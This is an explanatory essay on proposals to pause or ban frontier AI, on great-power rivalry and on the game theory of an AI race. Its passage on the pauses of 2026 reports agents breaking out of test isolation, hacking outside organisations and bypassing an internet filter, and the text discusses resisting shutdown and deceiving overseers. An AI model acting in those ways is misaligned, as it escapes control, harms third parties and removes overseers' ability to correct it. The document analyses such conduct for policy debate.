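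PauseAI argued that individual countries could pause immediately, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based. But it didn't expect any country to risk its competitive position for long while others carried on, so it wanted a global pause to follow.

If people disagree about whether to resume training, a six-month pause still ends on the due date unless somebody secures an extension, whereas PauseAI's wording keeps training stopped until somebody shows that it is safe. Similarly, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown in trials that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. But drug regulators know what a successful trial looks like, and nobody has designed an equivalent for superintelligence.

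FLI adopted a condition too. Its new appeal came out on 22 October 2025, the same day as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. As FLI's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* explains, the ban would stay in place until there was a broad consensus among scientists that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project.

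This request was narrower than the one in 2023. FLI described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so most AI research and every existing product could continue. That probably helped to attract an unusual mix of people, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

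The narrower target is harder to enforce because no instrument can measure how far a laboratory's next model is from superintelligence. If Yudkowsky is right that developers could reach superintelligence without noticing, a government would have to stop them well before that point, and FLI didn't specify how early.

The conditions are vague as well. If 80 per cent of AI researchers came to think that superintelligence could be built safely, but Hinton and Bengio still disagreed, some people would call that a broad consensus and others would not. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a favourable opinion poll, and it's unclear whether one country's public could consent on behalf of the rest. FLI wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, so the vagueness hardly matters in a short public statement, but a law would have to be more precise.

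### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September he went further, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

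Sanders wrote the new bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September. He introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

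The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed the definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI too. By 23 September, the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", in the wording of the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

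The summaries don't specify which humans the AI has to outperform. If the comparison is with an average adult, the systems of late 2026 may be quite close to the threshold. They are much further from it under FLI's definition, which requires AI to beat *all* humans by a wide margin.

The sponsors dealt with the speedometer problem by also banning certain warning signs, which they call precursor capabilities. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists them:

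- speeding up AI research substantially
- improving itself autonomously
- getting into protected infrastructure without permission
- resisting shutdown
- helping to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people to escape their oversight

An evaluator can at least test for these before a system is superintelligent. But Teknofilo points out that the law would then depend heavily on how good the tests are.

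The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would reach this threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or release any that the public did not already have. They could alter a system only to remove a precursor capability or to put it out of action. This is stricter than the 2023 letter in one odd respect. FLI wanted laboratories to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate and robust, and much of that work would be illegal under the bill.

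*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release.

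The pause would therefore end when the department was ready, even if researchers were no closer to knowing how to control a superintelligence. Companies would then go back to training advanced systems, while the ban on superintelligence stayed in place. This partly answers the worry that a pause would never end, since governments know how to staff a department. It also gives the president a lot of influence over the length of the pause, because presidents nominate the heads of departments. A president who disliked the pause could rush to fill the posts and accept weak rules.

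Executives and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. A company could lose its charter, its intellectual property and its equipment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet.

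Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump had told the United Nations the day before that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

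### The industry changes its position

Leading AI companies had already said they would stop under some conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if its technology got ahead of its safeguards.

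Anthropic gave up the firmest part of that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its development of stronger models to safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for a company that thinks a less careful rival would take its place. But if every laboratory adopted the same rule, only a laboratory with a significant lead could pause, so none would pause in a close race.

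Other leaders also said their restraint would depend on their rivals. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Nobody was organising a joint pause, so these statements committed the executives to little, but they suggest that the executives saw competition as the main obstacle.

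In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic described one reason for haste. It reported that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the trend held, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and writing code is only part of research. Still, a system that substantially speeds up AI research would have a precursor capability under the Sanders–Casar bill, and the leading companies may already have such a system.

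AI company employees followed in July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate on how fast they advance, and he called for cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one measure it could adopt alone. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

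An evaluator inside a company doesn't slow anything down, but could make a later slowdown more credible, because rivals would have someone other than the company itself to tell them what it was training. Amodei was asking for a managed pace, which is a good deal less than the other proposals demand:

| Proposal | Date | What stops | For how long | Who enforces | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
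| FLI's open letter | March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Confidence that effects are positive and risks manageable |
| Yudkowsky in TIME | March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | A coalition of states, by force if necessary | None given |
| PauseAI | October 2024, reworded February 2025 | Training of the most powerful general systems | Until the condition holds | National governments first, then a global agreement | Knowledge of how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
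| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until the conditions hold | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | March 2026 | Construction of new data centres | Until Congress acts | US government | A law that protects the public from AI's dangers |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | September 2026 | Training, modification and release of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | No fixed end | US government | A fully staffed department with rules in place |
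| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | September 2026 | Superintelligence and precursor capabilities | Permanently | US government | None |
| Amodei's essay | September 2026 | Nothing outright; companies coordinate their pace | Open-ended | Companies, outside evaluators and governments | Not applicable |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 after their own systems attacked other organisations. On 20 July OpenAI found that a group of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

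OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

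Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was much wider. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release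 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI set no end date this time and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the company to judge whether it had met its own condition. It had moved from a fixed period to a condition in about five weeks, much as the campaigners had over several years.

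Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in its announcement of 3 September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their promises. That was somewhat unfair after the August pauses, though both were partial and brief. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8 per cent in two weeks, and OpenAI had continued some of its work.

These episodes show that a leading laboratory can interrupt valuable training at short notice and later resume it. OpenAI still had a flagship model to release within days of resuming its largest run, so a short pause by one company need not be ruinous. Written promises may also matter less than embarrassing incidents, since Anthropic paused some of its work six months after weakening its promise to pause.

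These company pauses are poor evidence about a general pause. Each company stopped for its own reasons and decided for itself when to restart, so nobody had to trust a rival or check that it had stopped. The August pauses were too short for researchers to move elsewhere or for much unused computing power to build up. They were also meant to repair specific faults in containment, a far smaller job than learning to control a superintelligence or setting up a regulator.

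### After the November 2026 elections

The Trump administration continued to reject broader regulation that autumn. Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary commitments in late September. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that on 4 October Trump created a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy.

The Los Angeles Times had given the Sanders–Casar bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it did not get out of committee that autumn. The elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, with 2 Senate and 25 House races still undecided. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called on her party to put a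 pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from the first day.

The sponsors will have to start again, because bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027. Even if Democrats won every undecided race, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives. They would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto by Trump. A pause could pass before 2029 only if many Republicans supported it or the president changed his mind.

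An American law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but American companies would have to stop before any agreement existed. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to the bill for that reason.

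## The case for suspending great-power rivalry instead

Critics of Casar's bill treat competition with China as a fixed condition, but supporters of a truce want governments to suspend it.

Nobody seems to have published a plan for suspending great-power rivalry that names the parties, terms and duration. The idea exists as a retort to the 2023 letter. The closest published argument may be a 2023 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, which warned that the world was close to another global war and that the United States and China might stumble into the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up fighting. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, a blog response published within about a week of the letter, called nuclear war the most significant existential threat that is a real possibility today.

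The fullest argument comes from Macias (2023), an economist at Spain's central bank, who posted *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 April, three weeks after the letter. He doesn't ask for a truce, but he best explains why someone might worry more about rivalry than about AI.

### Macias's argument

Macias begins by arguing that nuclear weapons make other crises more dangerous. A financial crash or a long drought would not end civilisation, but it makes war more likely, and a war between nuclear-armed states can escalate. Suppose that a drought drives farmers across a border, the neighbouring state sends troops to stop them and the two armies clash. If both states have nuclear weapons, what would otherwise be a terrible regional war could destroy both countries' cities. Elsewhere on the forum, Macias wrote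 that there is only one precipice but many ways to fall from it. He added that about a third of humanity lives in nuclear-armed countries, but that estimate is too low, since India and China alone account for more than a third.

He then argues that if the yearly chance of nuclear war stays above some fixed level, however small, a war becomes almost certain over a long enough period. Humanity therefore needs what he calls an exit, a way to bring the yearly chance close to zero and keep it there, and he sees two such exits.

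The slow exit is social and economic. A conqueror could seize wealth when it came mainly from land, but an invader who captures a software company's offices gains little if the engineers have left. Trade also gives each country something to lose in a war, and rich and powerful people acquire property and friends abroad. Macias thought for about 25 years that this process was working. Then Xi Jinping replaced China's collective leadership with his own rule, Putin invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up its arsenal. Macias concluded that human institutions make mistakes too often for a world with nuclear weapons. He also thought that autocracies lack the ties between societies through which democracies learn to trust one another.

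The fast way out is technology, above all AI. Macias imagined an AGI that would predict events and devise political solutions better than human officials, and would have no nation or class of its own to favour. A country that followed its advice would gain a decisive advantage. He also listed some lesser technologies. Small reactors and dispersed factories would leave fewer targets whose loss could cripple a country, cheap rockets might make missile defence workable, and synthetic food could keep people alive through a nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities might cause. He argued that anyone who wants to ban AI should at least propose another way out.

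Macias's own history weakens his argument in one place. He calls 1983 the year of the highest nuclear risk in history, when a Soviet warning system raised a false alarm and Moscow seriously considered whether a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Political leaders ended the Cold War within eight years without any AI, which is probably the best precedent that supporters of a truce have. Macias could answer that the danger stayed high through the 1990s because Russia was unstable, and that the improvement in relations did not last. But one reversal shows only that the slow exit can fail, and he concedes that it is "not totally impracticable" and that each day of survival is another day to look for a solution.

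He ends by saying that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection", a phrase economists use about failing banks. Suppose a bank owes 100 and has assets worth 95. Its managers find a bet with an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 30. The bet loses 7.5 on average, but the owners want it. If the bet wins, they keep 10 after paying the debts. If it loses, the creditors bear the loss and the owners have nothing, as they would have had without the bet.

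Such a bet makes sense only for someone who has almost nothing left to lose. Humanity has no creditor to absorb the loss, and it has a great deal to lose unless nuclear war is both close to certain and nearly as bad as the worst that AI could do. Macias's readers challenged both assumptions.

### Survivors, and what they might build

A commenter named Jackson Wagner raised the longest objections. He accepted that nuclear war might be among the most likely causes of death for someone of Macias's age, and found a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent plausible. But he thought AI might be deadlier over a longer period. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of nuclear war over thirty years is about 14 per cent, and Wagner was not sure this exceeded the chance of an AI catastrophe. He said he would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for more AI safety research during a pause like the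 one FLI had requested.

Wagner and another commenter also pointed out that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who could rebuild, whereas a superintelligent AI might leave none. Under a copy of the essay on the Progress Forum, a third reader complained that Macias's whole argument depended on arsenals being able to kill everyone, when even pessimistic scientific estimates had about 40 per cent of people surviving.

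In his reply, Macias agreed that even a full exchange between NATO and Russia, followed by the worst nuclear winter, would not kill everybody. He asked what kind of societies would be left. He expected military aristocracies, regimes like North Korea's and large regions without any government, all living under the threat of invasion. Suppose, he wrote, that civilisation needs 1,000 years to recover and a major nuclear war happens every 150 years. If such wars come at random at that average rate, the chance of 1,000 years without one is

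e^(−1000/150) ≈ 0.0013,

or about 1 in 800. Humanity would almost never finish rebuilding.

This calculation assumes that people who have not recovered can still fight major nuclear wars at the old rate. That is doubtful, because they would need to maintain or replace warheads and missiles with a much smaller economy. Macias didn't expect the thousand-year cycle either. He thought it more likely that totalitarian states would organise everything around war and use nuclear weapons often. If AGI is possible, one of those states would eventually build it as a weapon. He therefore wanted the Western democracies of 2023 to build it first, because he thought they were the best version of humanity that could do so.

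In this reply, nuclear war is a cause of AI catastrophe, so someone who cares only about extinction by AI has a reason to prevent nuclear war too. But the argument doesn't show that anyone should hurry. Wagner agreed that a nuclear war would make societies more hateful and warlike, but he proposed a pause of a few years to set up regulation, followed by a decade of intensive safety research and slower, more centralised development. He thought the West would still be ahead of China after that. Macias never answered the proposal in the thread.

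They also disagreed about whether politics could offer a way out. Wagner hoped for better institutions, such as improved voting systems and governments that rely partly on prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of policies. Macias replied that Switzerland was already close to an ideal republic, and asked how anyone would export its system to Russia, China and North Korea against the will of ruthless elites. Wagner answered that competition from richer capitalist countries had forced China and Russia to abandon central planning.

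Macias's question is just as much a problem for his own plan. The elites who would refuse Swiss institutions would presumably also refuse to hand power to an AGI, especially one built in the United States. He answers that countries which followed the AGI would pull ahead of the others, so he too relies on competition to make governments change. A truce would have to allow such peaceful competition, or it would rule out both men's preferred solutions.

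Macias also used the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe, to argue that nuclear war is a greater danger than AI. Nuclear war could explain the silence because it would destroy civilisations before they spread. He thought AI could not, since an AI that killed its makers would survive and could spread across the galaxy. Wagner replied that if such AIs expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, their light reaches observers only shortly before they do, so people should expect to see nothing until then. Intelligent life may also just be rare. Given these other possible explanations, the silence is very weak evidence about which danger is greater on Earth.

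### The direct case against the pause

After Wagner sent him a reading list on AI safety, Macias reviewed some standard works on AI risk in a second post, *World and Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, and concluded that a pause was not advisable. His reason, as he later summarised it, was that developers were training specialised AI, so the existential risk from it was "still negligible" and regulation would be premature.

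He had given part of the reasoning in his exchange with Wagner. He complained that Yudkowsky's side wrote as if developers were raising alien squids that would eat everyone. He argued that the systems had learned to handle symbols, not to hunt mammals, and that nobody had trained them to preserve themselves. He was also impatient with estimates of doom, whether 1, 10 or 99 per cent. He regarded any mathematical model of the danger as a pretence of knowledge, since nobody knew which technical paths would lead to AGI or what it would want. He preferred to explore the technology and make researchers alert to its risks.

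The point about self-preservation is weaker than it sounds. An AI pursuing almost any long task has some reason to avoid being switched off, even if developers didn't train it to, because it can't finish the task otherwise. The claim about specialised AI has also held up badly. In April 2023, Macias cited the inability of cars to drive themselves in big cities as evidence that AGI was far away, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several of them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the intrusion and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. The intrusion was far from an existential catastrophe, but calling the risk "negligible" now requires a much better defence than it did in 2023.

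His two posts are also harder to reconcile than he suggests. He argues in the first that AI is powerful enough to end the danger of nuclear war, and in the second that it is too specialised to be a serious danger itself. These views are consistent if he means future AI in the first and present AI in the second. But if AGI was distant in 2023, a six-month pause would have delayed the end of the nuclear danger by six months at most, and the danger during those months would have been the same without a pause. By his own reasoning, a pause would do serious harm only if AGI is fairly near, in which case its risks are near as well.

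Uncertainty doesn't favour him either. If nobody can say what an AGI would want, then nobody can say that it would govern fairly.

### Three claims about rivalry and AI

People who answer the pause letter by pointing to nuclear war may be making any of three claims. Each supports a different policy.

**Rivalry is the greater danger.** If so, governments should spend more effort on reducing it, and a truce is a natural way to do that. But it doesn't follow that they should let AI research continue. A city with a serious fire problem and a lesser flood problem can buy fire engines and still repair the levee. To justify a truce instead of a pause on these grounds, a supporter has to show that the two compete for something scarce, perhaps the attention of heads of government or the concessions each side is willing to make. This is plausible, but it would need evidence. Whether rivalry is the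 greater danger is a separate and difficult question.

**Rivalry threatens AI progress.** A war could destroy the chip factories, power supplies and trade on which AI depends. Anyone who expects great benefits from AI therefore has a reason to want a truce, even if they think nuclear war is unlikely to kill most people. This argument won't persuade someone who wants AI to slow down anyway, but Macias's point about militarised survivors should. A war might delay AGI by decades, and the survivors who then built it might be the worst people to do so.

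**AI could end the danger of rivalry.** This third claim supports building AGI faster and doesn't support a truce. If AGI is what will end the danger, every year of delay is another year of exposure to nuclear war. Macias concludes that acceleration is "the only prudent strategy". A successful truce would remove much of his reason for haste, because it would make waiting less dangerous.

Macias saw no need for truce measures. He wrote in a comment on another post that the world needs no special measures to prevent nuclear war, because anything that makes people better off and spreads power more widely reduces the risk. He preferred preparing for the aftermath, for example by testing emergency food technology against present-day famine in Niger. His reliance on rising welfare is hard to reconcile with his essay, where he calls the same slow improvement too unreliable to depend on.

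A modest form of the third claim doesn't need AGI. The blogger who replied to the letter suggested that AI could search public information for signs of weapons activity and help negotiators find compromises, while humans supplied trust and empathy. As evidence, the blogger cited a 2022 Meta system that learned to negotiate with people in the board game Diplomacy. The game is weak evidence, because its players have agreed on the rules and know what winning means. Governments could use such tools during a pause, since existing models would remain available.

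Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* argues that competition between the great powers makes AI more dangerous. The United States and China want AI for its economic and military advantages, so each has a reason to hurry. If that's right, a truce would reduce the risks from both AI and nuclear war. It would also remove the most common objection to a pause, because governments that no longer feared each other's lead could slow down. On this view, governments could do both, starting with the truce.

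This seems to be the best argument for a truce, but it is incomplete. The same article notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also chasing enormous profits and the glory of being first. They would still compete for those if Washington and Beijing made peace.

The order also matters because a moratorium issued as an ultimatum from one rival to another could bring war closer. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* presents a scenario in which the American Congress fears Chinese AI so much that it demands a moratorium and prepares a nuclear strike in case China refuses.

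### What the powers would actually suspend

"Rivalry" covers too much for anyone to suspend all of it. American and Chinese carmakers compete for customers in Brazil, and no sensible truce would stop them. A workable truce would have to name particular measures, such as a ceasefire in current wars, a freeze on new nuclear deployments, an end to controls on selling technology, and a return to regular talks.

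| Measure | What changes | Main cost | How easily others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier AI | A few developers stop training runs above a limit | Later products, discoveries and revenue | Fairly easily while large runs need large data centres |
| Ceasefire | Armies stop firing and hold their positions | An invader may keep what it has taken | Easily for large attacks, poorly for sabotage and small clashes |
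| Freeze on nuclear deployments | No state puts more missiles or warheads into service | The weaker state stays weaker | Well for silos, poorly for warheads inside missiles |
| End to technology controls | Governments allow exports of advanced chips and tools | A rival gets more computing power for AI and weapons | Easily, since governments publish most of the rules |
| Regular talks | Officials and officers meet and exchange warnings | Very little | Easily, but meetings alone prove little |

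Talks are the easiest of these to arrange, and the dialogue on nuclear risk announced in Shenzhen is a start. But talks are also the furthest from a real suspension of rivalry, because governments can hold them every month and still build missiles.

The nuclear freeze looks most like a pause on AI, because both would stop additions above an existing level and leave what is already there. But a freeze would lock in China's much smaller arsenal and interrupt its programme to protect its ability to retaliate. That could leave China more afraid of an American first strike than it would be after finishing its new silos. A pause on AI would also favour whoever leads when it begins, but that lead is perhaps a year, and pausing doesn't make a laboratory easier to destroy.

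Ending technology controls would work against an AI pause. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Lifting the restrictions would remove a major Chinese grievance, but it would also add computing power to the AI race and make chips harder to trace.

A ceasefire could save the most lives in the short term. Because the three great powers are not openly at war with one another, it would have to cover the wars they fight against smaller states or support from a distance. Those smaller states would bear much of the burden. If Ukraine were ordered to stop fighting along the current front, for example, Ukrainians would have to leave their neighbours under occupation to ease tensions between larger powers.

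Regulators could define an AI pause by the computation in a training run, but there is no comparable measure of rivalry. If China replaced an old missile with a more accurate one during a freeze, it would have the same number of missiles but a more dangerous force, and the two sides could argue for months about whether that violated the freeze.

A six-month truce, matching the pause proposed in the letter, would not work well either. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and that a truce halves it. Six months of truce would lower the total risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the old yearly risk would return when it ended. If six months of safety research reduced the one-time risk of deploying a superintelligence from 10 per cent to 9, that gain would outlast the pause, though the research might achieve nothing. A short truce protects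 people mainly while it lasts, unless governments use it to build something permanent, so its supporters need a truce of decades. It is far from clear that rivals could agree to one or trust it.

*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes a narrower option, in which states develop advanced AI in a shared programme under multilateral oversight that each of them can verify. It argues that nobody will recognise when AI becomes militarily decisive until afterwards, so a state that fears permanent subordination may attack early. A shared programme would suspend the rivalry over AI while research continued, which is close to the proposal to suspend great-power rivalry and much easier to define. However, it would leave nuclear arsenals in place. It would also require American and Chinese officials to let each other into their most secret laboratories, which is at least as intrusive as the inspections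 a pause would need.

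## The case for racing on

The Trump administration would rather beat China than share an AI programme with it. On this view, no government can suspend great-power rivalry, so the sensible policy is to win. Whoever leads in advanced AI will gain lasting economic and military power, and a country that pauses will give up the lead to a rival that will not stop.

### Who wants to race

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects this and many similar statements in order to dispute them. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI that China controls. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of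 military systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment meaning getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Some leading Democrats agree about the stakes. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere.

Trump still held this position in September 2026, when several AI executives called for a slower pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who in August stressed the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

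In October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* by writing that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence that China would not stop, he cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But his objection is to a moratorium that only one country keeps, which FLI had not asked for. Hunter Ash, a social media commentator, doubts that any other kind is possible. "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," he wrote in 2026, in a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and then criticises.

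### How a lead could become power

Prasad and Welch replied to the 2023 letter with a fuller argument in *AI Race*. They distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a finish line, and only the order at the finish matters. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was indefinite because either side could always build another battleship, and Germany feared attack whenever its fleet was weaker. Prasad and Welch think AI competition resembles the naval race and that the United States therefore has to stay ahead all the time.

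One reason is economic. If two economies start at the same size and advanced AI lets one grow by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first will be almost twice as large as the second after ten years. In a long war, that difference can matter more than who starts with better weapons. The Axis powers had better equipment in the early years of the Second World War, but only the Allies could replace their losses. American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft, and the United States eventually supplied two-thirds of what the Allies needed.

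Prasad and Welch also fear a short period of Chinese parity. If Xi Jinping thought that China had caught up but would soon fall behind again, he might decide to move against Taiwan while he could. Prasad and Welch would therefore keep increasing the American lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". This is a large exception, and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show how large it is.

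### Why each side races whatever the other does

Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to pause or race to build superintelligence. The country that builds it first and keeps control gains 10, and the other loses 10. If that first country loses control, both lose 90. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

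Let the chance of losing control be 5 per cent. A country that races while the other pauses can expect

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5,

and the country that paused can expect

0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−90) = −14.

If both race, the possible win and the possible defeat cancel out, and each expects 0.05 × (−90) = −4.5. In each cell of this table, the American payoff comes first:

| | China pauses | China races |
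|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing, and if China races, it gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. The United States therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both race and each ends up with −4.5, although each could have had 0 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise to pause is unreliable because each country gains by breaking it, even if it is certain the other will keep its word.

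Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build a related model for RAND, a research organisation. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each can follow a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of hurrying, both countries tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because one country always builds AGI in this model, it addresses how fast countries should go and can't show whether both would prefer to stop.

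### What changes if both sides could lose control

Supporters of racing often compare it with the race to build the atomic bomb. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, points out that a superintelligence that escapes control is as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rival, whereas a bomb that works as designed leaves its makers unharmed.

The payoffs already include this shared loss, but at 5 per cent it is too unlikely to change either side's choice. The next table uses higher chances of the loss. Its last column shows how likely the other side must be to pause, at least, for a country to do better by pausing too.

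| Chance of losing control | Racing while the other pauses | Both racing | Pausing while the other races | Confidence needed that the other will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | No level is enough |
| 12% | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | 81% |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | −45 | −50 | 11% |

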